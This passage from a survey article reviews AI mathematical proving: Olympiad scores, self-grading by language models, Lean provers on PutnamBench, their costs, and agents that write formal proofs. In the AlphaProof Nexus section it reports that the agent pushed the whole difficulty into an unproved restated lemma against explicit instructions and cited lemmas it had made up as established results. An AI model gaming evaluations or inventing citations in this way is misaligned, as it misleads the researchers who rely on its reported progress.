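| 2025 | Aristotle | Formal | Five problems proved | Announced by 29 July | Harmonic prepared the statements | Lean |
| 2026 | Celia | Unclear | 42, according to Huawei | Set time limit | Unclear | IMO, according to press reports |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Probably natural | 42, according to Xiaohongshu | Set time limit | Probably not | IMO, according to Xiaohongshu |
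| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Natural | 30 | Contest time | No | Official IMO graders |

The table excludes four more perfect scores from 2026. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four systems himself and reported 42 points for each. The systems were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Axiom Math, according to KultureGeek (2026). Axiom's prover writes Lean proofs, so its score is the only one of the six perfect scores with a probable link to formal proof. According to Jurnalul, AI agents based on Claude graded the answers, including those from Claude Fable 5.

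A more careful test suggests that Das's results are partly right. In the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), researchers ran five models on the same problems, which the organisers had released after every model's training cutoff. A different frontier model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest both in its developer's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the researchers' own harness. GPT-5.6 Sol gained two points from the switch to AutoFyn, so it averaged at most 40 out of 42 in OpenAI's agent. The same switch raised the score of GLM 5.2, a weaker model, from 20.7 to 32.0. These results show that a strong model can solve the contest without Lean, but not what it could do without any symbolic tools, because coding agents can run programs as they work.

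### Why natural language caught up

As in geometry, a system that reads English needs no translation, so it can start when the exam does. AlphaProof's developers had a model that could produce millions of Lean statements for training, where errors were tolerable, but they had people translate the six exam problems. A natural-language system can also attempt any problem, including combinatorics problems whose grids, games and colourings are awkward to express formally.

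Google DeepMind said in a 2024 announcement that natural-language systems also had orders of magnitude more data to learn from, because there was very little human-written Lean. It added that these systems could produce convincing nonsense, whereas proofs written in Lean could be verified. The company had tried a natural-language system on the 2024 problems and said the results "showed great promise".

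AlphaProof could learn from millions of its own attempts because Lean checked which ones had worked. A natural-language system needs another way to check its proofs, since training on more text doesn't stop it from producing convincing nonsense. Developers found that a language model could do the checking well enough.

The simplest grader is an ordinary model prompted with detailed instructions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces one such prompt. A complete and rigorous proof earns 7 points, even if the solution also contains abandoned attempts, and a proof with minor errors earns 6. Substantial progress earns 1 point, but only if the grading guidelines mention it. Developers can also train a model specifically to grade and use its marks to train another model to write proofs. Moshkov and colleagues credit DeepSeekMath-V2 with an important version of this design,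 which adds a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the grader's assessment is reliable.

No experiment has separated the effects of these changes, and the underlying models also improved greatly between 2024 and 2026. But NVIDIA published its training data, code and submitted proofs, which makes the role of grading unusually easy to see.

### How NVIDIA's system grades its own proofs

NVIDIA trained two specialist versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. For the first, it used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to attempt nearly 16,000 hard problems, criticise the attempts and revise them. This produced 414,890 training examples. About 70% of them teach the model to judge proofs or to judge other assessments, and the rest teach it to write or revise proofs. NVIDIA trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that Nemotron solved in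 some attempts but not others.

During the contest, the three versions together wrote 384 attempts at each problem, using eight prompts that encouraged different strategies. Each of the two specialists then judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it was judged complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system sent up to 16 of the best proofs back for revision with the graders' criticisms, for up to eight rounds. It chose what to submit using a final round of 48 judgments per proof.

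NVIDIA's entry solved four problems and earned one point on each of the other two. Those two points for partial progress put it above the gold cutoff of 29. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 also solved four problems in 2024, when the cutoff was the same, but missed gold. A prover that outputs only finished Lean proofs is at a disadvantage under these rules because it has no partial argument to submit.

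The full run used about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to roughly 530 NVIDIA GB200 chips running through both exam sessions. The four correct solutions were ready within 76 minutes. After more than eight hours of searching, the system produced a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 points, but it made no further progress on Problem 3.

Checking and revision seem to have contributed more than the specialist training. On 30 development problems worth 210 points, the general version of Nemotron scored 162 when it ran the whole procedure by itself, and the better specialist scored 180. The proofs that the general version had accepted were worth 34 points in the first round and 145 by the eighth. Extra attempts alone don't explain this gain, because doubling one specialist's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised the number of problems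 with an accepted proof only from 13 to 14. All three versions together scored 188, but they used more computing power. A jury of three other AI models, not human graders, awarded these scores.

### What a formal proof still guarantees

A learned grader makes mistakes that Lean's kernel doesn't. Moshkov and colleagues tested their graders on 300 proofs from the development problems, using the AI jury's marks as the standard. The general version of Nemotron accepted 31.6% of the incorrect proofs when all eight of its judgments had to agree. The panel that NVIDIA used in the contest accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones.

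| Grader | Votes needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version of Nemotron | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Contest panel | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Contest panel, relaxed rule | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Contest panel, more relaxed rule | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strict rule makes sense because wrongly accepting a proof ends the search, while a wrongly rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can still revise or submit it. Two of the 25 accepted proofs still fell short of full marks. One had a minor formal error. The other deserved no marks because its symmetry argument was invalid and a counterexample refuted its answer, yet all three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all 24 judgments.

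Grading with different models doesn't necessarily fix this. By the end of the contest, NVIDIA's internal grader had given its submission about 32 points, and the separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had given it roughly the same score. The official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which both sets of models had marked too generously. The researchers conclude that the models miss the same errors.

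People checking a Lean proof only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, whereas grading an informal proof takes much more work. On a forum before the 2025 contest, Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed how to get AI systems' informal proofs marked. Myers assumed that a score comparable with a student's requires the IMO's own marking schemes, which are not public. He wrote that developers who wanted a proper independent assessment should already have been asking the organisers for coordinators to mark their work.

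A correct proof in English earns the same seven points at the Olympiad as one in Lean, because expert graders are available to check it. Formal verification would still have helped during NVIDIA's search, because Lean would have rejected the invalid symmetry argument and the system would have continued searching.

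## How far have purpose-built Lean provers come, and at what price?

A proof checker is useful only if a prover can write proofs it accepts, and in 2024 hardly any could. For PutnamBench, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin translated problems from the undergraduate Putnam contest into Lean by hand. In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) announced the collection in *PutnamBench* and reported that the methods his team had tried could solve one of its 640 Lean problems. In August 2026, Logical Intelligence reported in *Aleph prover* (2026) that its own prover had solved all 672 problems in an enlarged set.

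### Three ways to build a prover

The simplest design is a language model that reads a theorem in Lean and writes the whole proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, all open models from 2025, use this design. Their developers used both formal proofs and reinforcement learning to train them. If Lean rejects a proof, the model can start again or, in Goedel-Prover-V2's self-correction mode, use the error message to repair the proof.

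Purpose-built Lean provers do well on miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems whose test half has 244 problems. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, which proved 74.6% with four attempts per problem, 92.2% with 8,192, and 92.6% with 1,024 attempts that included self-correction. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, it proved only 86 of 644. Proofs at that level often take hundreds of lines of Lean, and a model that writes them in one piece has to get every line right.

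ByteDance's Seed-Prover instead splits a theorem into lemmas and stores the ones it has proved, so the next attempt can concentrate on the rest. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that the system solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems in its light setting and 331 in its medium setting. Combinatorics remained a weak point. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the successor solved 580. It used 10 days of computing on one NVIDIA H20 chip per problem, compared with 18 for the earlier version.

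In the third design, a general language model plans the proof in ordinary language before anything goes into Lean. Hilbert, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, is the best documented example. Aleph uses a similar loop, in which it breaks the problem into parts, tries to prove each in Lean, and revises the plan according to which parts succeed. Logical Intelligence calls it an "orchestration layer" and paired it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for PutnamBench, so the purpose-built part of Aleph is mainly the engineering around the model. AxiomProver, which ranked first on lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, probably belongs here too, but its developer has described it only as an ensemble of agents.

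### One theorem, step by step

Putnam 1988 B1 is among the easiest problems in the contest's history. It asks for a proof that, for any integers a and b of at least 2, the product ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1, where x, y and z are positive integers. For example, 2 × 3 = 6 can be written this way with x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1. Hilbert might well prove this on its first attempt, but the problem is short enough to illustrate what the system does when that attempt fails.

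1. A specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, makes four attempts at the whole theorem. Suppose that Lean rejects them all.
2. A general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searches Lean's library, Mathlib, for useful theorems and writes a proof in English: take x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1. All three are positive, and multiplying out gives ab.
3. Gemini turns the English proof into a Lean outline. Each intermediate claim gets a `have` line, with the placeholder `sorry` where its proof should go:

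```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      a * b = x * y + x * z + y * z + 1 := by
  have hx : 0 < a - 1 := sorry
  have hy : 0 < b - 1 := sorry
  have hab : a * b =
      (a - 1) * (b - 1) + (a - 1) * 1 + (b - 1) * 1 + 1 := sorry
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, hx, hy, by norm_num, hab⟩
```

4. Lean confirms that the outline would prove the theorem if the three claims held. Gemini copies each claim out as a separate theorem, together with the assumptions it needs.
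5. The specialised prover makes four attempts at each claim. Here `hx` follows from `ha`, and `hab` is routine algebra.
6. If the prover fails on a claim, Gemini judges whether the claim is true. Had it copied `hx` without the assumption `ha`, the claim would be false, because a could be 0. Hilbert would then go back and correct the outline.
7. If a claim is true but the prover can't manage it, Gemini tries a short proof itself. If that fails as well, Hilbert splits the claim into smaller ones in the same way, up to five levels deep, and finally joins all the proofs together.

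Hilbert's performance depended mostly on the general model it used as a planner. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role, it solved 462 of 660 PutnamBench problems. With gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model, and the same specialised prover, it solved 88, about as many as the prover solves alone. Changing the specialised prover mattered much less. On miniF2F, replacing the 32-billion-parameter prover with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 99.2% to 98.4%.

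Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself solved only 49.1% of miniF2F in Lean, even with 16,384 attempts per problem. It could do the mathematics but could not reliably write long formal proofs. The full system avoided this problem by splitting proofs into pieces that Lean could check separately. The specialised prover solved about 75% without splitting, and the full system solved 98.4% with two levels of splitting.

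### From one solved problem to 672

| Date | System | PutnamBench problems solved | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best of the methods first tried | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts per problem for GPT-4o |
| March 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts per problem |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | 18 H20-days per problem |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | Up to five levels of splitting |
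| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | $100 limit per problem |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 10 H20-days per problem |
| December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | $300 limit on problems left over |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $1,000 limit on problems left over |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | A further $500 limit on the last few |

The set grew because contributors added missing problems and then the 12 from the 2025 contest. The budgets are in different units and are hard to convert. Counting attempts made sense when each attempt was a fresh proof, but Hilbert and Aleph adjust how much work they put into each part as they run.

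General models did poorly at first. In March 2025 Tsoukalas gave several of them one attempt at each problem, without feedback from Lean. After he corrected a scoring bug, the totals were three solved for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one for DeepSeek R1 and none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of the failed proofs looked right but had Lean syntax errors, and he predicted that a model able to revise its proofs using Lean's errors would do much better. Hilbert's results confirmed this within six months, using the same Gemini model as the planner.

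miniF2F had already run out of difficulty by then. Seed-Prover reached 99.6% and Hilbert 99.2%, and both failed on the same problem from the 2007 Olympiad shortlist. *Ax-Prover* (2025) calls the set saturated.

The count of 672 comes from Logical Intelligence, which says it submitted its results to PutnamBench's maintainers for verification on 25 August 2026 and that they appeared the same day. Lean makes it easy for the maintainers to check such a claim if they have the proofs, but there is no similar check on the company's costs and running times.

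A perfect score also depends on how the problems are stated. About 60% of Putnam problems require contestants to find an answer as well as prove it, according to the *PutnamBench* project page. The benchmark allows developers to test both skills, but Tsoukalas's own tests included the correct answer in the statement. The formal statements of 28 problems also did not match the English versions. Aleph had access to both versions and proposed corrections, which people checked and the maintainers accepted. Earlier systems may have lost points on some of these problems because of the errors.

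PutnamBench also omits some Putnam problems. At 12 a year, the contests from 1962 to 2025 contained about 768 problems, and the benchmark covers roughly seven in eight. The others may be awkward to state in Lean. When the benchmark came out, Lean developers noticed that Mathlib had no convenient way to express the area of a triangle, and one problem about areas in space used a nonstandard definition.

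### What a formal proof costs

Aleph's average cost per solved problem rose from about $23 in November 2025 to about $74 in August 2026. Logical Intelligence's successive reports show why:

| Run | Newly solved | Average cost of these | Average for all solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 500 | $23.39 | $23.39 |
| December 2025 | 137 | $168.20 | $54.23 |
| January 2026 | 31 | $349.46 | $67.93 |
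| August 2026 | 4 | About $1,084 | $73.98 |

The last batch's average is calculated from the totals before and after it. Each later run raised the average because it attempted only the problems still unsolved, which were harder. The first 500 problems did not become more expensive. The December edition of Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that the company also switched to more expensive models, because the higher limit let it use them better.

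The two averages also cover different spending. The November figure in Logical Intelligence (2025) covers only successful proofs, not the 160 problems that Aleph failed to solve. At about $100 each, those failures cost some $16,000, more than the $11,669 spent on the successes. Including them raises November's average to about $55 per solved problem. By August no unsolved problems were left, so the $74 average includes nearly all the failed attempts. The main exception is that the company excluded money spent on problems with faulty statements before they were corrected.

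One could test whether proofs are becoming cheaper by running a newer system on the same problems. The comparison between Seed-Prover versions comes closest to this. Version 1.5 used 44% less computing per problem than its predecessor and raised the share solved from 50.4% to 87.9%. This suggests that the price of a fixed task is falling, although ByteDance reports chip-days rather than dollars.

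The cost also varies widely between problems. Aleph's cheapest proof cost nine cents and its most expensive $1,468.74. The average proof took just over six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean, and the slowest took almost three days, according to the January edition of Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). In March 2025, Tsoukalas paid about three cents per problem for OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt each one once, but it solved none.

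### How long the proofs are

AxiomProver attempted the Putnam on 6 December 2025, receiving the problems from an official proctor after each three-hour session began. It solved 8 of the 12 by the end of the exam and the other 4 over the following days. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* includes all 12 proofs and a command for rechecking them. The proofs total 11,861 lines of Lean and took about 105 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

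| Problem | Lines of Lean | Minutes | Tokens | Solved during the exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 (matrices) | 960 | 107 | 8 million | Yes |
| A5 (permutations) | 2,054 | 518 | 9.1 million | No |
| A6 (divisibility) | 588 | 259 | 16 million | No |
| B3 (shortest proof) | 340 | 43 | 2.9 million | Yes |
| B4 (sums in a matrix) | 1,061 | 112 | 249,000 | No |

Axiom counts B1 and B5 as solved during the exam but lists their times as 270 and 354 minutes, longer than the 180-minute session for those problems. The figures may be the total time of agents working in parallel.

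Problem A5 gives the clearest comparison with an ordinary proof. Axiom writes that its mathematicians and its prover both found the idea of cutting a permutation at its largest or smallest number and treating the two pieces separately. The argument takes a couple of paragraphs in English. If that means 20 lines, the Lean version is about 100 times as long, because it spells out every special case. Axiom notes that nobody has tried to shorten the file.

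Problem A4 shows what takes up the extra lines. It asks for the smallest k for which 2,025 matrices of size k × k can be arranged in a ring so that each commutes only with itself and its two neighbours. Two matrices commute if multiplying them in either order gives the same result. AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto a unit vector. Two such projections commute exactly when their vectors are parallel or perpendicular, so for k = 3 it is enough to find a ring of 2,025 vectors in ordinary space in which only neighbours are perpendicular. Most of the Lean proof checks that such a ring exists, a fact that a mathematician would be inclined to call obvious.

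A proof's length is a poor guide to the problem's difficulty. Almost all of Axiom's mathematicians failed to solve problem A6, yet its proof is among the shorter ones. For B4, one of them had a solution that can be explained with a single picture, while AxiomProver instead used 1,061 lines of case-checking. Aleph's proofs average 924 lines, close to AxiomProver's 988, so long proofs don't seem peculiar to one system.

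### Has the gap with informal proofs closed?

In 2025 general models could solve far more Putnam problems in English than provers could solve in Lean. Varambally and colleagues cite a study by Dekoninck and colleagues, in which human graders found that reasoning models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems informally. At the time, the best public prover solved about 13% formally, a gap of 70 percentage points. Hilbert reduced the gap to 13 points in September 2025, and Aleph reduced it to about seven in November. Seed-Prover 1.5 passed the 83% figure in December.

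The informal models have improved since then, though I don't know by how much. They can't score above 100%, so if Aleph's result is right, formal provers no longer trail them in the number of problems solved on this benchmark.

The remaining difference is effort. The provers use hours of computing and roughly a thousand lines of Lean for an argument that may fit on a page of English.

Scores on the old problems may also overstate the provers' ability. Nobody had published Lean proofs of them when the benchmark came out, but English solutions have been available for years, and a planning model may have been trained on them. The 2025 contest avoids this problem. AxiomProver's full score there suggests that the ability is real, though four of its solutions came late, which suggests that formal proof still slowed it down.

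### Definitions outside the library

Almost all of this progress has been on problems that use Mathlib's definitions, which provers see constantly in training, but mathematicians often introduce their own. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the difference with 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch. It pairs each exercise with an equivalent one that uses Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 drafted these translations, and human experts corrected the 33 in which they found problems.

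With 128 attempts per exercise, the open provers solved an average of 63% of the exercises in the Mathlib version and 38% in Tao's. The best of them, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2, fell from 72.7% to 49.3%. The drop depended on how many unfamiliar definitions an exercise needed. On exercises that needed none, the provers solved 68% in the Mathlib version and 67% in Tao's. On those that needed ten or more, they solved 53% and 6%.

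One exercise is to prove backwards induction: if a property holds for n, and holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2 succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. Taylor and colleagues attribute the overall gap to unfamiliar definitions, but in this example Tao's version also required more work, because the prover had to reconstruct lemmas about addition and order that Mathlib already provides.

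General models' scores fell less. GPT-5.1, with only eight attempts per exercise, dropped from 64.7% to 52% on Tao's version, slightly ahead of the best specialised prover. Taylor and colleagues did not test planning systems such as Hilbert or Aleph, and the provers they did test had at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the systems with the highest PutnamBench scores.

Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) found a much larger difference in combinatorics on words, a field that studies sequences of symbols and that Mathlib does not cover. On 90 theorems, existing specialised provers solved between 1.1% and 8.9%, and a general model without special tools solved 58.9%. Their system, LAMP, which gives a general model a planner, Lean feedback and a library of the field's definitions, solved 96.7%. Srinivasan and Patawar wrote both the library and the test, and they acknowledge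 that LAMP is less competitive on general mathematics.

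## Does a general model with a proof checker match a purpose-built prover?

The best PutnamBench systems combined a general language model with a trained prover or a great deal of engineering. Since January 2026, several groups have tested how much of this support a newer model still needs. Their results provide good evidence, with some exceptions, that a general agent can write Lean proofs without a specialised prover, but very little evidence that it can do without Lean.

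### Four agents for open problems

The most informative test comes from AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*. A user supplies a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, and marks the parts of the file that the agent may edit. The agent has to return a file without `sorry` that Lean accepts. A validator then checks that the agent hasn't altered the theorem itself. The team built four versions:

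- Agent A is Gemini 3.1 Pro in a loop with Lean. The model edits the file, Lean tries to compile it, and any error message goes back to the model. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file.
- Agent B can also send an unproved step to AlphaProof, the prover from the 2024 Olympiad, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof is useful because it reveals a false step in the plan.
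- Agent C adds evolutionary search to agent A. Ten copies of the prover share a database of unfinished proofs and build on each other's work. Lean can't tell which of two unfinished proofs is closer to success, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks them by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The rankings become Elo ratings, as in chess, which guide the choice of drafts to develop.
- Agent D has both AlphaProof and evolutionary search.

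One of the problems is number 125 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Write down every sum of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and every sum of distinct powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on), then add one number from each list. Every whole number up to 61 can be made this way, but 62 and 63 can't. The question, open since 1996, is whether the share of numbers up to N that can be made stays above some fixed positive level as N grows. An agent equipped with AlphaProof settled it as follows:

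1. Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline with four unproved lemmas.
2. AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes. It failed on the fourth, which contained nearly all of the difficulty.
3. Gemini split the fourth lemma into smaller claims. One was that some powers of 3 and 4 lie very close together in relative terms, and another was that the sums leave a gap near such a pair.
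4. After four more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained in under three minutes, and the validator accepted the file.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran agent D on all 353 Erdős problems that had Lean statements in a public repository, with up to 3,000 sessions per problem. It solved nine, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Two others are variants of the catalogued problems, and one of these variants did not come from Erdős.

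The team also had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures, about 9%, that passed a manual review for correct translation and novelty.

Mathematicians also used agent D on their own research. In algebraic geometry, it solved two of four open problems, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimisation, the researchers let it change an algorithm's step schedule as well as the proof, and it found a new schedule with a better guaranteed convergence rate.

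### The simplest agent solved the same nine

The team chose agent D for the large run because simple loops were doing poorly on competition problems at the time. It later tested the other versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. Agent A, which used neither AlphaProof nor evolutionary search, solved all nine.

| Agent | Components | Attempts per problem | Cost of a solution, on six problems |
|---|---|---|---|
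| A | Gemini and Lean | 100, each with one prover | The basis for comparison |
| B | A plus AlphaProof | 100, each with one prover | Similar to A on four, lower on two |
| C | A plus evolutionary search | 10, each with ten provers | More expensive per attempt than A |
| D | A plus both | 10, each with ten provers | Two to five times lower than A on two, about double on the rest |

The mean cost varied with the agent and the number of attempts, reaching roughly $250 on the cheapest of these six problems and roughly $1,000 on the most expensive. The costs for B and D exclude AlphaProof's computing, which the team estimates at $60 per problem. Including it would change the comparison by no more than the margin of error.

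Agent D's savings came on problems 125 and 138, where it was also much faster, so removing the specialised prover made some hard problems more expensive. Weakening the general model had a larger effect, since agent A solved none of the nine problems when it ran on smaller Gemini models. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

However, the test included only problems that agent D had already solved, so agent A could match D's total but never beat it. Nobody ran A on the 344 problems that D missed. It might have solved some of them, particularly as results vary a lot from run to run.

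Agent A also had an advantage because it got 100 attempts at each of nine problems that were known to be solvable, whereas D had to find those nine among 353. The figure of a few hundred dollars per problem excludes the failed searches. If each of those had cost $300, the 344 failures would have added more than $11,000 to the price of each solution. We therefore know that the simple agent can solve these nine problems, but not how much it would have cost to use it on all 353.

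In many of the highest-rated unfinished proofs, the agent moved the whole difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, then left that lemma unproved. It did this despite explicit instructions not to. Other drafts relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results from the literature, but the researchers found that it had made them up.

### A coding agent takes the Putnam

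A specialised prover was one of the options in AlphaProof Nexus. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, left it out from the start. They took Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran it on Claude Opus 4.5, and gave it four kinds of tool:

- A Lean interface shows the agent which goals remain at any point in a proof, reports errors, and lets it try several tactics at the same step.
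- LeanDex, a search engine, finds existing Lean theorems from a description in ordinary language.
- An "informal prover" writes proofs in English. One copy of Gemini 3 Pro drafts a proof, a second copy checks it three times, and the draft goes back for revision until it passes all three checks or reaches 20 rounds.
- A "discussion partner" lets the agent consult other language models when it is stuck.

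The Lean interface gives the agent much the same view of a proof that a human user has. The agent can try a tactic and see how it changes the goals before building on it, whereas a model that writes a whole proof in one go has to predict those changes.

The agent solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, matching AxiomProver. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 and Aristotle 10. The researchers turned off internet search so the agent couldn't look up solutions. They budgeted about $50 per problem, but raised this to about $300 for B6 and $1,000 for A5, for a total of roughly $1,800, or $150 per problem. They describe these amounts as a guide to relative effort, not exact accounts. The agent worked on one thing at a time and still finished seven of the 12 problems faster than AxiomProver, though A5 took 34 hours.

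With only Claude Code and Lean, though, the agent solved four problems, compared with 11 when it also had the informal prover. It solved A5 after the researchers gave the central lemma to a separate subagent, which could work without the rest of the proof filling up its context. GPT-5.2 gave the subagent hints in English. So the agent had mostly lacked mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, which other general models could provide. Hilbert's score had similarly depended far more on its planner than on its trained prover.

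How the agent used the informal prover also mattered, at least on problem B4. The agent had a complete Lean proof after five rounds when Gemini revised its proof in response to criticism, but still had none after ten rounds when Gemini wrote a fresh solution each time.

A general agent can also do work outside a prover's usual task. Liu and colleagues used theirs to formalise a recent paper on the Brascamp–Lieb inequalities, a family of results in analysis. Two human experts and the agent produced over 8,000 lines of Lean, working on and off for less than two weeks. The agent added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems. It sometimes recognised that a statement was false and corrected it, which helps in a joint project but would be a serious problem in a test. AlphaProof Nexus files have protected sections to prevent such changes.

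### Where a trained prover still led

The main evidence that a purpose-built prover does better comes from Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*. Their benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, and they could state 298 of them in Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2, the open prover that Hilbert used, scored 21.88%, while GPT-5.4 scored 10.62%.

These two scores come from different conditions, since only Goedel-Prover-V2 could use Lean's responses to guide its search. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where it could check its proofs in Lean and search the library. Codex solved 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve without these tools.

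The published percentages correspond to 70 of 320 problems solved by Goedel-Prover-V2 and 34 by GPT-5.4 alone. If Codex also solved all of those 34, its total would be 55, or about 17%. We can therefore roughly estimate that the feedback loop and other tools would account for 21 of the 36 problems separating GPT-5.4 from Goedel-Prover-V2. Goedel-Prover-V2 would still be ahead, with only 32 billion parameters.

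GPT-5.4 seems to have had more difficulty with Lean than with mathematics. It correctly answered 64.2% of the questions that asked for an answer without a formal proof, and it picked the most useful theorem or method in 82.9% of the multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three rounds, while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. Both models improved, mainly because they could fix local errors such as bad syntax. The error messages helped much less when the plan was wrong. Most of the coding agents' proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's built a chain of three or more intermediate results.

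Specialised training has drawbacks. Hints about which theorem to use helped two general DeepSeek models but made two earlier Goedel provers worse. Experts also rewrote 30 problems in an equivalent form. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six of them only in the original form and none only in the new form, while GPT-5.4 solved two only in the original and one only in the new. These counts are small, but they fit the TaoBench result, in which trained provers struggled with unfamiliar definitions. No system, including Codex, solved any of the topology problems.

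### What newer general models can do

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and general models have been improving quickly at Lean. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 92% of a sample of miniF2F problems when it could revise each proof up to 32 times. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved less than half of the full test. That 92% roughly matches Goedel-Prover-V2's best score, although the sample may be easier or harder than the full test.

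The most direct comparison with a purpose-built system is Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. According to Epoch AI, models can search Mathlib and run code, and they have up to 40 turns per problem. These were some of the results on 29 October 2026:

| System | Type | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
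| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100% | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| AlephProver | Purpose-built | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |

AlephProver cost nearly 17 times as much per problem as Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the same score, so the extra machinery is no longer worth the cost on problems of this difficulty. But four systems score 100% on this test, so it can't show which of them would do best on harder problems. AlephProver also used a general model for its PutnamBench runs, so the price difference may come mostly from the engineering around the model rather than from a trained prover.

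Much harder theorems appear on the Lean AI formalization leaderboard. Its organisers at lean-eval chose problems that should mostly be beyond the public frontier models of the time, even with simple software coordinating those models. Most of the theorems have a known proof in ordinary mathematical language, which the system must translate into Lean. An early copy of the rankings had ByteDance's Seed Prover first with 45 problems solved. By 23 November 2026, lean-eval listed AxiomProver first with 264 and a team called Humanfia second with 262.

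Humanfia's entry is labelled "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", but the team says it kept that name from earlier submissions. In its notes, the team credits Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, along with GPT-6.1 Sol for one of the hardest proofs. The team's software splits a theorem into smaller statements, which agents prove in parallel and can't change. General models can therefore come within two problems of the leading prover when software organises their work well enough.

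The ranking is much weaker evidence of what a general model can do by itself, because outside teams submit the proofs and can use as much computing power as they like. Humanfia also started some runs with notes on the route to a proof, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. Few people with an ordinary coding agent could reproduce its proof of a 2013 theorem about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. The proof fills 5,271 Lean files, and just checking it takes almost three hours on four processor cores.

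This is also not a clean test of trained provers against general models. Axiom has said little about what AxiomProver contains, so its two-problem lead may have nothing to do with specialised training. Harmonic's Aristotle is at a disadvantage because the organiser usually dropped any problem that Aristotle could solve in a single query.

### Can the checker go too?

All of these systems kept Lean. A direct test of Lean's contribution would run the same general agent on the same problems with and without Lean, then have experts grade both sets of proofs. Neither the AlphaProof Nexus comparison nor the Numina ablation did this. They show only that the specialised prover has become less important.

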